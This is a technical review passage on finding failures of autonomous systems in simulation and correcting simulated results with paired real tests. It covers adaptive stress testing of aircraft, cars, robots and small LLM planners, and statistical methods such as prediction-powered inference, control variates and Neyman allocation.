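ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS, which cuts unnecessary alerts. In some of the cases where only ACAS X failed, an aircraft was climbing or descending so fast that the later warning left too little time. The developers could weigh these failures against the benefit of fewer alerts.

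The team kept the ten best paths from each starting situation. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near-collision for ACAS X alone, compared with 39 for TCAS alone in the reverse search. The difference is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, though Lee and colleagues found it reassuring. Paths from the same starting situation aren't independent, and the counts depend partly on how easily the search finds each kind of failure. The large random simulations are better evidence. In those, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the safety case.

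### From aircraft to pedestrian crossings

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses these disturbances.

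Seeds give tree search only coarse control over disturbances. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated values, so the search can't make a disturbance slightly smaller, and one seed sets every pedestrian's movements at once. A neural network can adjust each value separately, and it found a more probable collision than tree search did in all three scenes the team tried.

The savings in computing are less clear. In two scenes the network needed about 1 million simulator steps or fewer, compared with 491 million and 1.61 billion for tree search. In the third, it needed 800,000, compared with 1.85 million. But the team multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed to be confident in its results. Without that factor, the network's advantage falls to about 6-fold and 16-fold in the first two scenes, and in the third tree search needs fewer steps than the network, 18,500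 compared with 800,000.

This first network had to read the simulator's internal state and had to be trained anew for every starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both limits with a network that remembers its earlier choices and takes the starting positions and speeds as an input. They divided the possible starting situations into 32 regions. The new network found a collision in all 32, compared with 21 for tree search.

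That comparison favours the new network because it could start anywhere in a region, while tree search started only from the centre. The new network found 25 collisions when it started from the centres, while networks trained separately for each centre found 29 or 30. But the most probable collision overall started away from the centres, so the separate searches could not have found it.

### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

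In two of the three crossing scenes, the collision was the pedestrian's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) argues that the method in general tends to return crashes that the car could not have avoided, and to return the same kind of crash repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the standard search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had stopped well before the crossing.

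Corso and colleagues dealt with each problem by changing the score, which they called *reward augmentation*. To find crashes that were the car's fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes unsafe. Under the new score, a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. Every collision they recorded with this score involved some improper driving, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

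To get more variety, they added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found.

| Type of failure | Standard score | Score with a bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car follows another too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving software, up from none. But engineers have to define in advance which crashes are the car's fault, and the search will ignore any crash outside that definition. Corso and colleagues assumed an instant reaction because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn that industrial users should choose such settings with care.

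### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

A search that needs tens of thousands of steps is practical only in a fast simulator, and fast simulators are usually crude. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and then looked for similar ones in a slower, high-fidelity one. They used the *backward algorithm*, which OpenAI researchers had developed to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration.

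The algorithm starts in the high-fidelity simulator, ten steps before the last step of the failing path. From there only a little has to go wrong, so the network can quickly learn to cause the failure. The algorithm then moves the starting point back four steps at a time and keeps training the network until it can cause a failure from the beginning. The network can depart from the original path, which helps when the failure from the low-fidelity simulator doesn't quite work in the high-fidelity one. If the algorithm moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the path as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator.

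The team tried this at a pedestrian crossing, with a different gap between the two simulators each time.

| What the cheap simulator got wrong | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds, not 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
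| Simple sensors, not simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

Whether this saves money depends on how much a cheap step costs relative to an expensive one. In the third case, 112,000 cheap steps saved 26,200 expensive ones, so the method saves money only if a cheap step costs less than about 23% as much as an expensive one. In the fourth, it would save money even if both kinds of step cost the same.

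Starting from the network already trained in the fast simulator further reduced the steps needed in the slow one, to about 6% of those in a direct search in the second and third cases. But in some cases this shortcut failed completely where a fresh network succeeded. The team also tried the method on DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed commercial simulator, and found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

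All of these case studies ended with a failure in the expensive simulator, so they don't show how reliably the algorithm rejects false failures. The method also doesn't work for the last step, from simulation to the real world, because nobody can restart a real car thousands of times from half a second before a crash.

### No failure rate, and no proof of safety

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer say that adaptive stress testing doesn't aim to estimate the total probability of failure. They add that a search guided by failures found in a low-fidelity simulator may be worse at finding failures that exist only in the high-fidelity one. An estimate of the total probability based on such a search could be much too low.

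Estimating the total probability of failure takes much more computing than finding the likeliest failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that estimating a simulated lander's failure rate, about one in 1.8 million, took 2 billion random runs and 520 days of computing.

Even a perfect search can mislead an engineer about which kind of failure is most common. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in 10,000, while another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The second kind is ten times as common, at one in 1,000, but the search will return the first. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the likeliest failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. That bound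 applies to each path separately, but not to the total probability of many paths. It also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that searches can settle on a local one.

The ranking also depends on the simulator. If its model of pedestrians makes sudden turns too rare, the search will avoid paths that contain them, even if real pedestrians often turn suddenly. Finding no failure, as with the 82 aircraft encounters, proves little for the same reasons.

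### From simulated failures to real tests

The output is still useful for deciding how to use scarce real tests. An evaluator with 100 real tests might first run many searches from different starting situations, with a bonus for finding varied failures. Engineers can then group near-duplicates, drop crashes that no system could have avoided, and rank the rest by probability.

On a test track, testers can move a dummy pedestrian along the path that the search found, but they can't make a real sensor produce a particular error at a particular moment. One safe run therefore doesn't show that the system is safe. If a failure happens on half of all attempts, five safe runs in a row will occur about 3% of the time, so a few safe repeats are often enough to reject a failure rate that high.

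In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a more systematic way to build a shortlist. Their method uses the real results so far to correct the simulator's predictions, then groups the scenarios with high predicted risk and tests the one nearest the centre of each group.

With a four-legged robot and 30 real tests, about 60% of the tests chosen this way were failures, compared with 50% for a rival method. The difference was clearer for severe failures, which made up about 20% of the tests chosen this way and none of the rival method's. These figures come from only two repetitions of the experiment.

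How much the simulator helped depended on how closely its results matched the real ones. In a test of software that detects vehicles in photographs, the correlation between results on synthetic and real images was about 0.5, and using the synthetic results raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. In a driving test where the correlation was about 0.15, the simulated results added little.

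The shortlisted tests have no importance weights, so an evaluator who also needs to estimate the failure rate has to set aside some of the 100 tests for a random sample.

### Ships, language-model planners and agents

Engineers still use the method on physical systems. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems whose internal workings the testers can't see.

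*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that choose a simulated car's next manoeuvre from a written description of the traffic. The researchers froze the traffic at one moment and used tree search to change the description. The search could remove a sensor's readings, add noise, reorder the details or change the instructions on driving style, giving 240 possible versions. The model answered each version five times, and in most of the experiments the search was rewarded when the answers disagreed.

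The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. One version of Meta's Llama gave more than two different answers to about 60% of the descriptions, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen did so for about 24%. The team also ran shorter searches that covered a quarter of the descriptions, and concluded that these were an efficient substitute for the full search. However, both the short and full searches found this much disagreement in nearly the same share of descriptions, about 45% on average. A random quarter should give the same share, so by this measure guiding the search added little.

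Their score also left out the probability of each disturbance, so the search looked for the changes that confused the model most, however unlikely they were. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for sensor failures that are rare in practice, which would partly restore the original aim of finding the likeliest failure.

Two related methods search for failures of language models more generally, though neither is called adaptive stress testing. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to write and check new test questions, and searches more heavily on topics where the model keeps failing. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests agents on tasks that a program can check, and uses explanations of earlier failures to design new tests. Searches like these can show that a weakness is easy to trigger. To rank weaknesses by how often users will run into them, an evaluator would also need a model of what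 users ask, comparable to the radar data behind the ACAS X encounters.

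## Measuring the gap between simulated and real results, and correcting for it

An evaluator who uses a simulator only to find failures can check each one with a real test, but one who wants to use the simulated scores has to know how far they are from the real ones. A *paired test* measures this gap directly by running the same scenario in the simulator and in the real world. Robotics researchers first used paired tests to judge how good their simulators were, and more recently to correct simulated averages.

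### Correlation and rank agreement

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared simulated and real scores for robots that navigate buildings, and measured the gap by the correlation between the two across several trained models. A correlation of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

The researchers then tuned the simulator to raise this correlation. They tried 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements, each with and without "sliding", which lets a simulated robot that hits a wall glide along it. With the best settings, nearly all the models had similar simulated and real scores. Turning sliding off lowered the simulated scores, so the researchers suspected that entrants to a 2019 navigation contest that had allowed sliding would do worse on a real robot.

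*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) extended this work to robot arms. It introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common robot-arm workspaces. The systems under test were *policies*, which are programs, usually neural networks, that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Someone choosing between policies cares mostly about their order, so the researchers also used a measure of ranking called *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

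MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy's penalty is therefore the largest gap between its real success rate and that of any policy it is misordered with. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 80% and 30% gives each a penalty of 0.5, while swapping policies at 80% and 78% gives each a penalty of only 0.02. The score is zero if the simulator orders every pair correctly.

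### A perfect ranking with a wrong prediction

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* found a strong correlation between results in the SIMPLER simulator and real results, in more than 1,500 paired tests on two robots and eight families of tasks. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) then compared six policies on four tasks, with 50 runs of each in SIMPLER and 50 on a real arm, and found much larger errors, for example in the results for the policy Open π0.

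| Task for Open π0 | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 34 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Close the drawer | 24 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| All four | 109 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

On the sink task, SIMPLER does well by both standard measures but greatly underestimates the best policy's success rate. Open π0 succeeded in 94% of real trials but only 12% of simulated ones. The other five policies never succeeded on the real arm, and none succeeded more than 3 times in 50 in simulation. Open π0 therefore came first in both, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation across the six policies is 0.85.

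The totals are misleading too. Over all four tasks, Open π0 succeeded 54.5% of the time in simulation and 61.5% in reality, but the simulator overestimated its success rate by 76 percentage points on the basket task and underestimated it by 82 on the sink task. These two errors nearly cancel in the total.

In other cases the ranking was wrong as well. The policy that closed the drawer most often in simulation did so in 41 of 50 attempts, but only 13 times on the real arm. Another policy closed it twice in simulation and 46 times on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences in appearance and physics between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others.

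They responded by reducing the human work that real tests require. Their system, AutoEval, uses one neural network to put the objects back after each run and another to judge success from a camera image. A single robot completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three human interventions. The results had a correlation of 0.942 with those of human-run tests, and an MMRV of 0.015.

AutoEval also makes mistakes. For Open π0 folding a cloth, it recorded 12 successes in 50 trials, while human evaluators recorded 3. Success rates also drifted down after about eight hours because the motors overheated, so the robot now rests for 20 minutes every six hours. An approach like this helps when staff time limits the number of real tests, but it helps much less when tests are scarce because they are dangerous.

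### Newer simulators and agent-written programs

Simulators have improved since then. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds a simulated scene from a video of the real one, and reports an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five types of policy. *SceneRig* (2026) works from a single photograph. In its own comparison, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.92 in its scenes and 0.84 in SimFoundry's.

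These correlations come from few data points. SceneRig's is based on ten combinations of policy and task. If the ten were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.69 to 0.98, which includes SimFoundry's 0.84.

Policies can also keep their order while all of them do worse in reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real robot. The ranking was identical, but every policy scored higher in simulation. The top two policies succeeded 29 and 24 times out of 45 on the real robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so even the ranking is uncertain.

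Some newer systems under test are robot programs written by AI agents. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews this work and concludes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. It adds that a simulator's ability to rank policies is evidence more about benchmarks than about any one program. One exception it cites is ReSkill, which rebuilds a task in simulation from one demonstration and develops a program there. *RESET* (2026) also develops programs in a simulated copy of the task, then runs them unchanged on four real robots.

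| Programs and robot | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| ReSkill, eight tasks | 90% (72 of 80) | 78% (62 of 80) |
| RESET, xTrainer | 97% | 91% (73 of 80) |
| RESET, dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% (76 of 80) |
| RESET, ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% (61 of 80) |
| RESET, Unitree G1 humanoid, four tasks | 84% | 33% (13 of 40) |

Some drop should be expected here however good the simulator is, because the agent revises each program until it works in simulation, so the simulated score partly reflects how well the program fits that particular simulator. *Agentic RSR* (2026) reports a similar drop in whole tasks solved. Its programs solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 on the real robot.

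The humanoid's result matters most for an evaluator. The three fixed robots had gaps of 1 to 6 points, and an evaluator who had measured only those would have had no reason to expect the humanoid's gap of 51 points.

### Do the two results match in a single trial?

A simulator can predict the right success rate while failing in the wrong scenarios, so evaluators compare simulated and real outcomes trial by trial. SceneRig's simulated outcome matched the real one in 69 of 100 trials, even though its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.92. The rates agreed better than the individual trials because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a rate.

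*RESET* reports much higher agreement. For each real trial, the researchers used the first camera image to recover the objects' positions, recreated them in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer robot and 90% on the ARX LIFT2.

The ARX LIFT2's 90% agreement is stronger evidence than the xTrainer's 95%. When a robot nearly always succeeds, simulated and real results will usually match by chance. With the xTrainer's success rates of 97% and 91%, unrelated results would agree 89% of the time, so 95% is only a modest improvement. With the ARX LIFT2's rates of 80% and 76%, unrelated results would agree about 66% of the time, so 90% shows that the simulator distinguishes easy layouts from hard ones.

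Even a simulator that reproduced the robot exactly, including its randomness, wouldn't match every real trial, because a robot doesn't always repeat its own results. If the robot succeeds on 80% of attempts at one scenario, two real attempts will agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and so will a real attempt and a simulated one. A simulator that always predicted success would match 80% of the time, but it wouldn't show which attempts fail. An evaluator who gets a figure like SceneRig's 69% therefore needs to repeat some real tests before attributing the mismatches to the simulator.

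Real conditions can also change between tests. Li and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and then in none of 8 from the same starting conditions after someone reorganised the laboratory. A paired test is useful only if the real half took place under the conditions the evaluator cares about.

### Adding the average error back

Paired tests can also correct a simulated average. Suppose the evaluator runs n paired tests and k extra scenarios in simulation only, all drawn at random from the deployment distribution. Let Yᵢ be the real result of paired test i and Sᵢ its simulated result, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Let S′ⱼ be the result of extra simulation j. The corrected estimate is

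(1/k) × Σ S′ⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

The first term is the simulated failure rate. The second, called the *rectifier*, is the average of the real result minus the simulated result over the paired tests. On average, the first term equals the simulator's true failure rate, E[S], and the rectifier equals E[Y] − E[S]. Adding them cancels E[S] and leaves E[Y], the real failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is.

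Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. They developed it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where a computer can label every image but people can check only a few.

Take the evaluator with 10,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones, and suppose the 100 paired tests come out as follows.

| | Real failure | Real pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 12 | 10 |
| Simulated pass | 4 | 74 |

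The system failed in 16% of these scenarios in reality and 22% in simulation, so the rectifier is −6 percentage points. If the system fails in 18% of the other 9,900 simulations, the corrected estimate is 18% − 6% = 12%.

The estimate can also be written as 16% + (18% − 22%), which shows why it differs from the real average of 16%. The paired scenarios had a higher simulated failure rate than the rest, which suggests that the evaluator happened to draw a hard sample, so the method lowers the real average to compensate.

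But in this example, the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise. The variance of Y − S is 0.136, slightly higher than the 0.134 of Y alone, so the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points with or without the simulator. The simulator's ten false alarms add about as much noise as its twelve correct predictions remove. Full correction helps only if the covariance of S and Y is more than half the variance of S. If simulated and real results have equal variance, that requires a correlation above 0.5.

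### Correcting by the right amount

The remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with *control variates*, an older technique for reducing noise in simulations. They multiply the simulated results by a number β:

(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − βSᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βS′ⱼ

Setting β to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, because the simulated terms still cancel on average. Its variance is

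(1/n) × [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(S, Y) + β² Var(S)] + (1/k) × β² Var(S)

This is a quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best value, β = k/(k + n) × Cov(S, Y)/Var(S). Putting that value back into the formula gives

(1/n) × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²] × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The variance with real tests alone would be Var(Y)/n, so the term in square brackets is the factor by which the simulator reduces it. That factor is never above 1, so with the best β a poor simulator does no harm.

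In the example, the correlation is 0.56 and the best β is about 0.49. The estimate becomes 16% − 0.49 × 4% = 14%, and its standard error falls from 3.7 to about 3.1 percentage points. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 145 real tests.

As k grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 − ρ², so each real test is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones, however much simulation the evaluator runs.

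| Correlation | Most that each real test can be worth | Largest share of real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.59 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 0.72 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few simulations per real test. With 100 paired tests and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real results, 1,000 extra simulations make each real test as informative as 1.9 real tests without simulation, and 9,900 raise that to 2.05. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 extra simulations would raise it to 3.8. An evaluator with spare computing time would usually gain more from a slower, more faithful simulator than from more simulations.

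### Why rare failures gain so little

The formula uses the correlation between simulated and real results across individual scenarios, not across the average scores of different policies. A benchmark's correlation of 0.92 across policies therefore can't be used in it. For rare failures, the correlation across scenarios can be low even when the simulator is very useful.

Suppose a system fails in one real scenario in 1,000. The simulator predicts every one of these failures, but also gives nine false alarms for each. The correlation between simulated and real results is then only 0.31, so each real test paired with a simulation is worth at most 1.11 real tests used alone. Also, 100 randomly chosen paired tests will probably contain no real failures, in which case β can't be estimated from them.

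The same simulator would be extremely useful for importance sampling, because all the failures are in the 1% of scenarios it flags. Correcting an average works well for fairly common outcomes, or for graded scores such as the distance to the nearest car.

### What 60 paired tests saved

The variance formula describes the precision of an estimate, but an evaluator also needs a confidence interval that can be trusted with few real tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) presents SureSim, a method for computing one. SureSim uses the full correction and computes the interval with a technique that assumes only that the scores lie within known limits, so the interval is valid for any number of randomly drawn tests.

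They tried it on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which they copied into the simulator from photographs. The first policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. They gave partial credit, for example half a point for a successful grasp.

To get a useful correlation, they used the same random seed in simulation and in the real tests, because the policy makes random choices. They also ran each simulated test from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores, since a real object is never exactly where the simulator puts it. The extra runs take only computing time.

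| Test of SureSim with 60 paired results | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, varied objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, varied objects, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The saving at a correlation of 0.72 is about half of the 52% that the control-variate formula allows. Part of the difference comes from providing a guarantee that holds for small samples, and part may come from using the full correction instead of the best β. With 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. More simulation would have helped little. In the π0 experiment at a correlation of 0.59, SureSim had nearly reached its limit after 500 extra simulations.

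The tomato policy's correlation of 0.72 required 300 physical runs, because each of its 60 real results was the average of five runs with the same object. Averaging removes some of the randomness, so the correlation for single runs would probably have been lower.

The two π0 experiments used the same policy and simulator, and differed only in that one included a fourth starting position for the object. That position was harder both in simulation and in reality, and including it raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.59. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position would be harder, but couldn't predict differences among the other three. An evaluator could get some of the same benefit without a simulator by fixing in advance how many real tests to run from each position.

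A correlation between simulated and real results measured on one mix of scenarios may not hold on another. Badithela and colleagues offer a hedged version of SureSim that also computes an interval from the real tests alone, which limits the loss if the simulator turns out to be useless.

SureSim's guarantee also requires that the extra simulated scenarios come from the same distribution as the real ones. The extra objects in these experiments came from online libraries of 3D models, after the researchers had removed kinds of object with no real counterpart. If the remaining models were still easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate would be too high. The rectifier wouldn't correct this error, because it is calculated from only the paired objects. Comparing the simulated scores of the two sets of objects would be a simple check.

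### The dispute over small samples

Badithela and colleagues don't accept control variates as a way to get guaranteed intervals from few tests. They object to the inputs to the variance formula, not the formula itself, because an evaluator doesn't know the true variances or the correlation and has to estimate them from the paired tests.

Luo and colleagues put these estimates into the formula and build an interval from the result, using one of several methods. Chebyshev's inequality works for any distribution if the variance is known, while the central limit theorem gives narrower intervals but is only approximate in small samples. They acknowledge that choosing β from the same tests adds a very small bias, which separate data would remove.

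Badithela and colleagues reply that Chebyshev's inequality needs the true variance or an upper bound on it. An estimate from a small sample can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. Using separate data makes the estimate right on average, but it will still sometimes be too low.

Suppose the simulator and reality disagree in 2% of scenarios. Then 60 paired tests have a 30% chance of containing no disagreements. If that happens and the tests include some failures, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the formula counts every simulated run as a real one. Adding simulations narrows the interval further around an estimate that may be off by up to two percentage points. For a system that fails in 1% of real scenarios, that error could be twice the true failure rate.

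Badithela and colleagues looked for this effect with two versions of one simulator that differed in lighting, treating one as reality. The correlation between the two versions was 0.97. As they added simulated runs, the control-variate intervals contained the reference answer less often. They note that this reference answer, which came from only 400 runs, was itself uncertain, so the experiment supports their argument but doesn't establish how large the problem is.

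Chebyshev's inequality can also make intervals too wide. It gives about 3.2 standard errors on each side at 90% confidence and 10 at 99%, while a normal approximation gives 1.6 and 2.6. In the same experiment, the control-variate intervals were narrower than those from real tests alone at 90% confidence but not at stricter levels, while SureSim's were narrower at every level tested.

For a safety decision based on a few dozen paired tests, SureSim's kind of interval is the better choice, even though it saves fewer tests. With several hundred paired tests of a common outcome, variance estimates are much more reliable, so the choice of interval matters less.

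### From ordinary driving to a four-legged robot

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, tested control variates on real driving. They rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator that generates camera views from the recordings. For each drive they compared two measurements: the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

There were 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones at intersections, and 75 and 423 on curved roads. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 for both measurements, and the method cut the variance by 70% to 83%. For closest distance at intersections, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. That is close to the limit of 919, the total number of drives, because even with a perfect simulator, a simulated drive can't add more precision than a real one.

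This case favours the simulator because the same driving software produced both the recordings and the simulated drives, so the simulated car had little reason to leave its recorded path. If engineers change the software, the car may behave in ways the recordings don't cover, and the engineers would have to measure the correlation again. The measurements were also averages over ordinary driving. Even a precise figure for the average closest distance doesn't give the crash rate, and Luo and colleagues warn that averages can miss rare but serious problems.

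The results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. The researchers commanded it to move at various speeds and measured the difference between its actual and commanded speeds over two seconds. They ran 200 paired tests and 400 extra simulations. The correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator cut the variance by 0.3%.

They then trained a model on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real results. But the evaluator can't reuse those 50 pairs in the estimate, and losing a quarter of the pairs raises the variance by a third. With that increase included, the method cut the variance by about 6%.

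Luo and colleagues say that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure compares 200 real tests with the 145 pairs needed for the estimate, and leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Counting all 200, the gain equals about 12 extra real tests. Some of that gain may come from the commanded speed rather than the simulator, if fast commands are harder to follow.

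Training the prediction model on other data leaves more pairs for the estimate. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used a driving simulation in which other cars don't react to improve estimates from one in which they do, which takes more compute. They trained the prediction model partly on other kinds of road scene. At intersections, control variates cut the variance by up to 22% without the model and 35% with it. A model trained entirely on other scenes still raised the correlation, and left all the pairs for the estimate.

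### One average, one system

A corrected average does not show where the system fails. For Open π0, the rectifier over all four tasks is +7 percentage points. Adding it to the overall simulated success rate gives the correct real rate of 61.5%. But adding it to each task's simulated rate gives 97% for the basket task, where the real rate was 14%, and 19% for the sink task, where the real rate was 94%.

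An evaluator who needs each task's success rate can calculate a separate rectifier for each task. But 100 paired tests spread evenly over four tasks leave 25 per task, and a success rate near 50% estimated from 25 real tests has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A trained prediction model like that of Luo and colleagues is a compromise that learns from all the pairs but adjusts the simulated result for each scenario. Its predictions for any one kind of scenario can still be wrong.

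The rectifier is also specific to the system tested. On the sink task, it would be +82 points for Open π0 and −6 for Octo, another of the six policies, in the same simulator. A new version of a system may exploit the simulator's errors in a new way, especially if its developers used that simulator to improve it. The evaluator can keep the old simulator for the new version, but needs a new random set of paired tests to measure how far the simulated scores are from real results.

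## Choosing which real tests to run next

An evaluator who picks paired tests at random will use most of them on scenarios where the simulator was right. The same number of real tests usually gives a more precise estimate if more of them are run in scenarios where the outcome, or the simulator's error, is hard to predict.

### Dividing tests among groups

Survey statisticians faced a similar problem long before there were simulators. Neyman (1934) showed that, for a fixed total sample, the most precise average comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. *Optimum Allocation* (2025), a set of university course notes, extends the rule to groups whose tests cost different amounts. The number of tests in group j is then proportional to

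Wⱼ × σⱼ / √cⱼ

where Wⱼ is the group's share of use, σⱼ is the standard deviation of its results and cⱼ is the cost of one test. Because of the square root, a group whose tests cost four times as much gets half as many tests as it otherwise would, relative to the other groups. Cost here means money, time or wear. The rule isn't designed for tests that may harm outsiders.

For pass-or-fail results with failure rate f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). In the earlier example, the simulator flags 5% of scenarios, and the system really fails in 20% of those. If it also fails in one unflagged scenario in 200, multiplying each group's share of scenarios by its standard deviation gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 for the flagged group and 0.95 × 0.0705 = 0.067 for the unflagged group. So 77 of 100 equally costly tests should go to the unflagged group. If flagged tests cost four times as much, perhaps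 because they damage hardware, the flagged group's share of the tests falls from 23% to 13%.

The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations before testing. Neyman proposed estimating them in a preliminary study, and a simulator can serve the same purpose. But he warned that adjusting the sample sizes wrongly can give worse estimates than sampling each group in proportion to its size. That happens here if the evaluator believes that unflagged scenarios fail only once in 10,000.

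| How the evaluator divides 100 real tests | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 5 | 95 | 1.13 |
| Half to each group | 50 | 50 | 0.99 |
| Neyman's rule, with the true failure rates | 23 | 77 | 0.87 |
| Neyman's rule, with the wrong guess | 68 | 32 | 1.21 |

Neyman therefore recommended proportional sampling when nobody has good estimates of the variation within each group.

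### Deciding at random whether to test for real

Neyman's rule assumes that the evaluator has already decided how many tests to run. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the best ratio of cheap results to expensive ones as well. The paper's cheap results are an automated judge's ratings of a language model's answers, but the mathematics also applies when the cheap results come from simulation and the expensive ones from real tests.

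The evaluator draws T scenarios from the deployment distribution and simulates all of them. Each scenario x then gets a real test with probability r(x). If S is the simulated result and Y the real one, the estimated failure rate is

(1/T) × Σ [Sₜ + (Yₜ − Sₜ) × ξₜ/r(xₜ)]

where ξₜ is 1 if the evaluator ran the real test and 0 if not. When r is 1/15, the evaluator sees about one correction in 15 and counts it 15 times. This is the rectifier again, with weights that allow the evaluator to test some scenarios more often than others. The estimate stays unbiased provided that r is never zero.

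The simplest policy uses the same probability r for every scenario. Let V be the variance of the real results and D the average squared difference between simulated and real results. For pass-or-fail tests, D is just the share of scenarios in which the two disagree. The estimate's variance is (V − D + D/r)/T. If a simulated test costs c and a real one costs C, the total cost is T × (c + rC). The best compromise is

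r = √[(c/C) × D/(V − D)]

as long as D is less than V × C/(C + c). If D is larger, the formula says to run every test for real and ignore the simulator.

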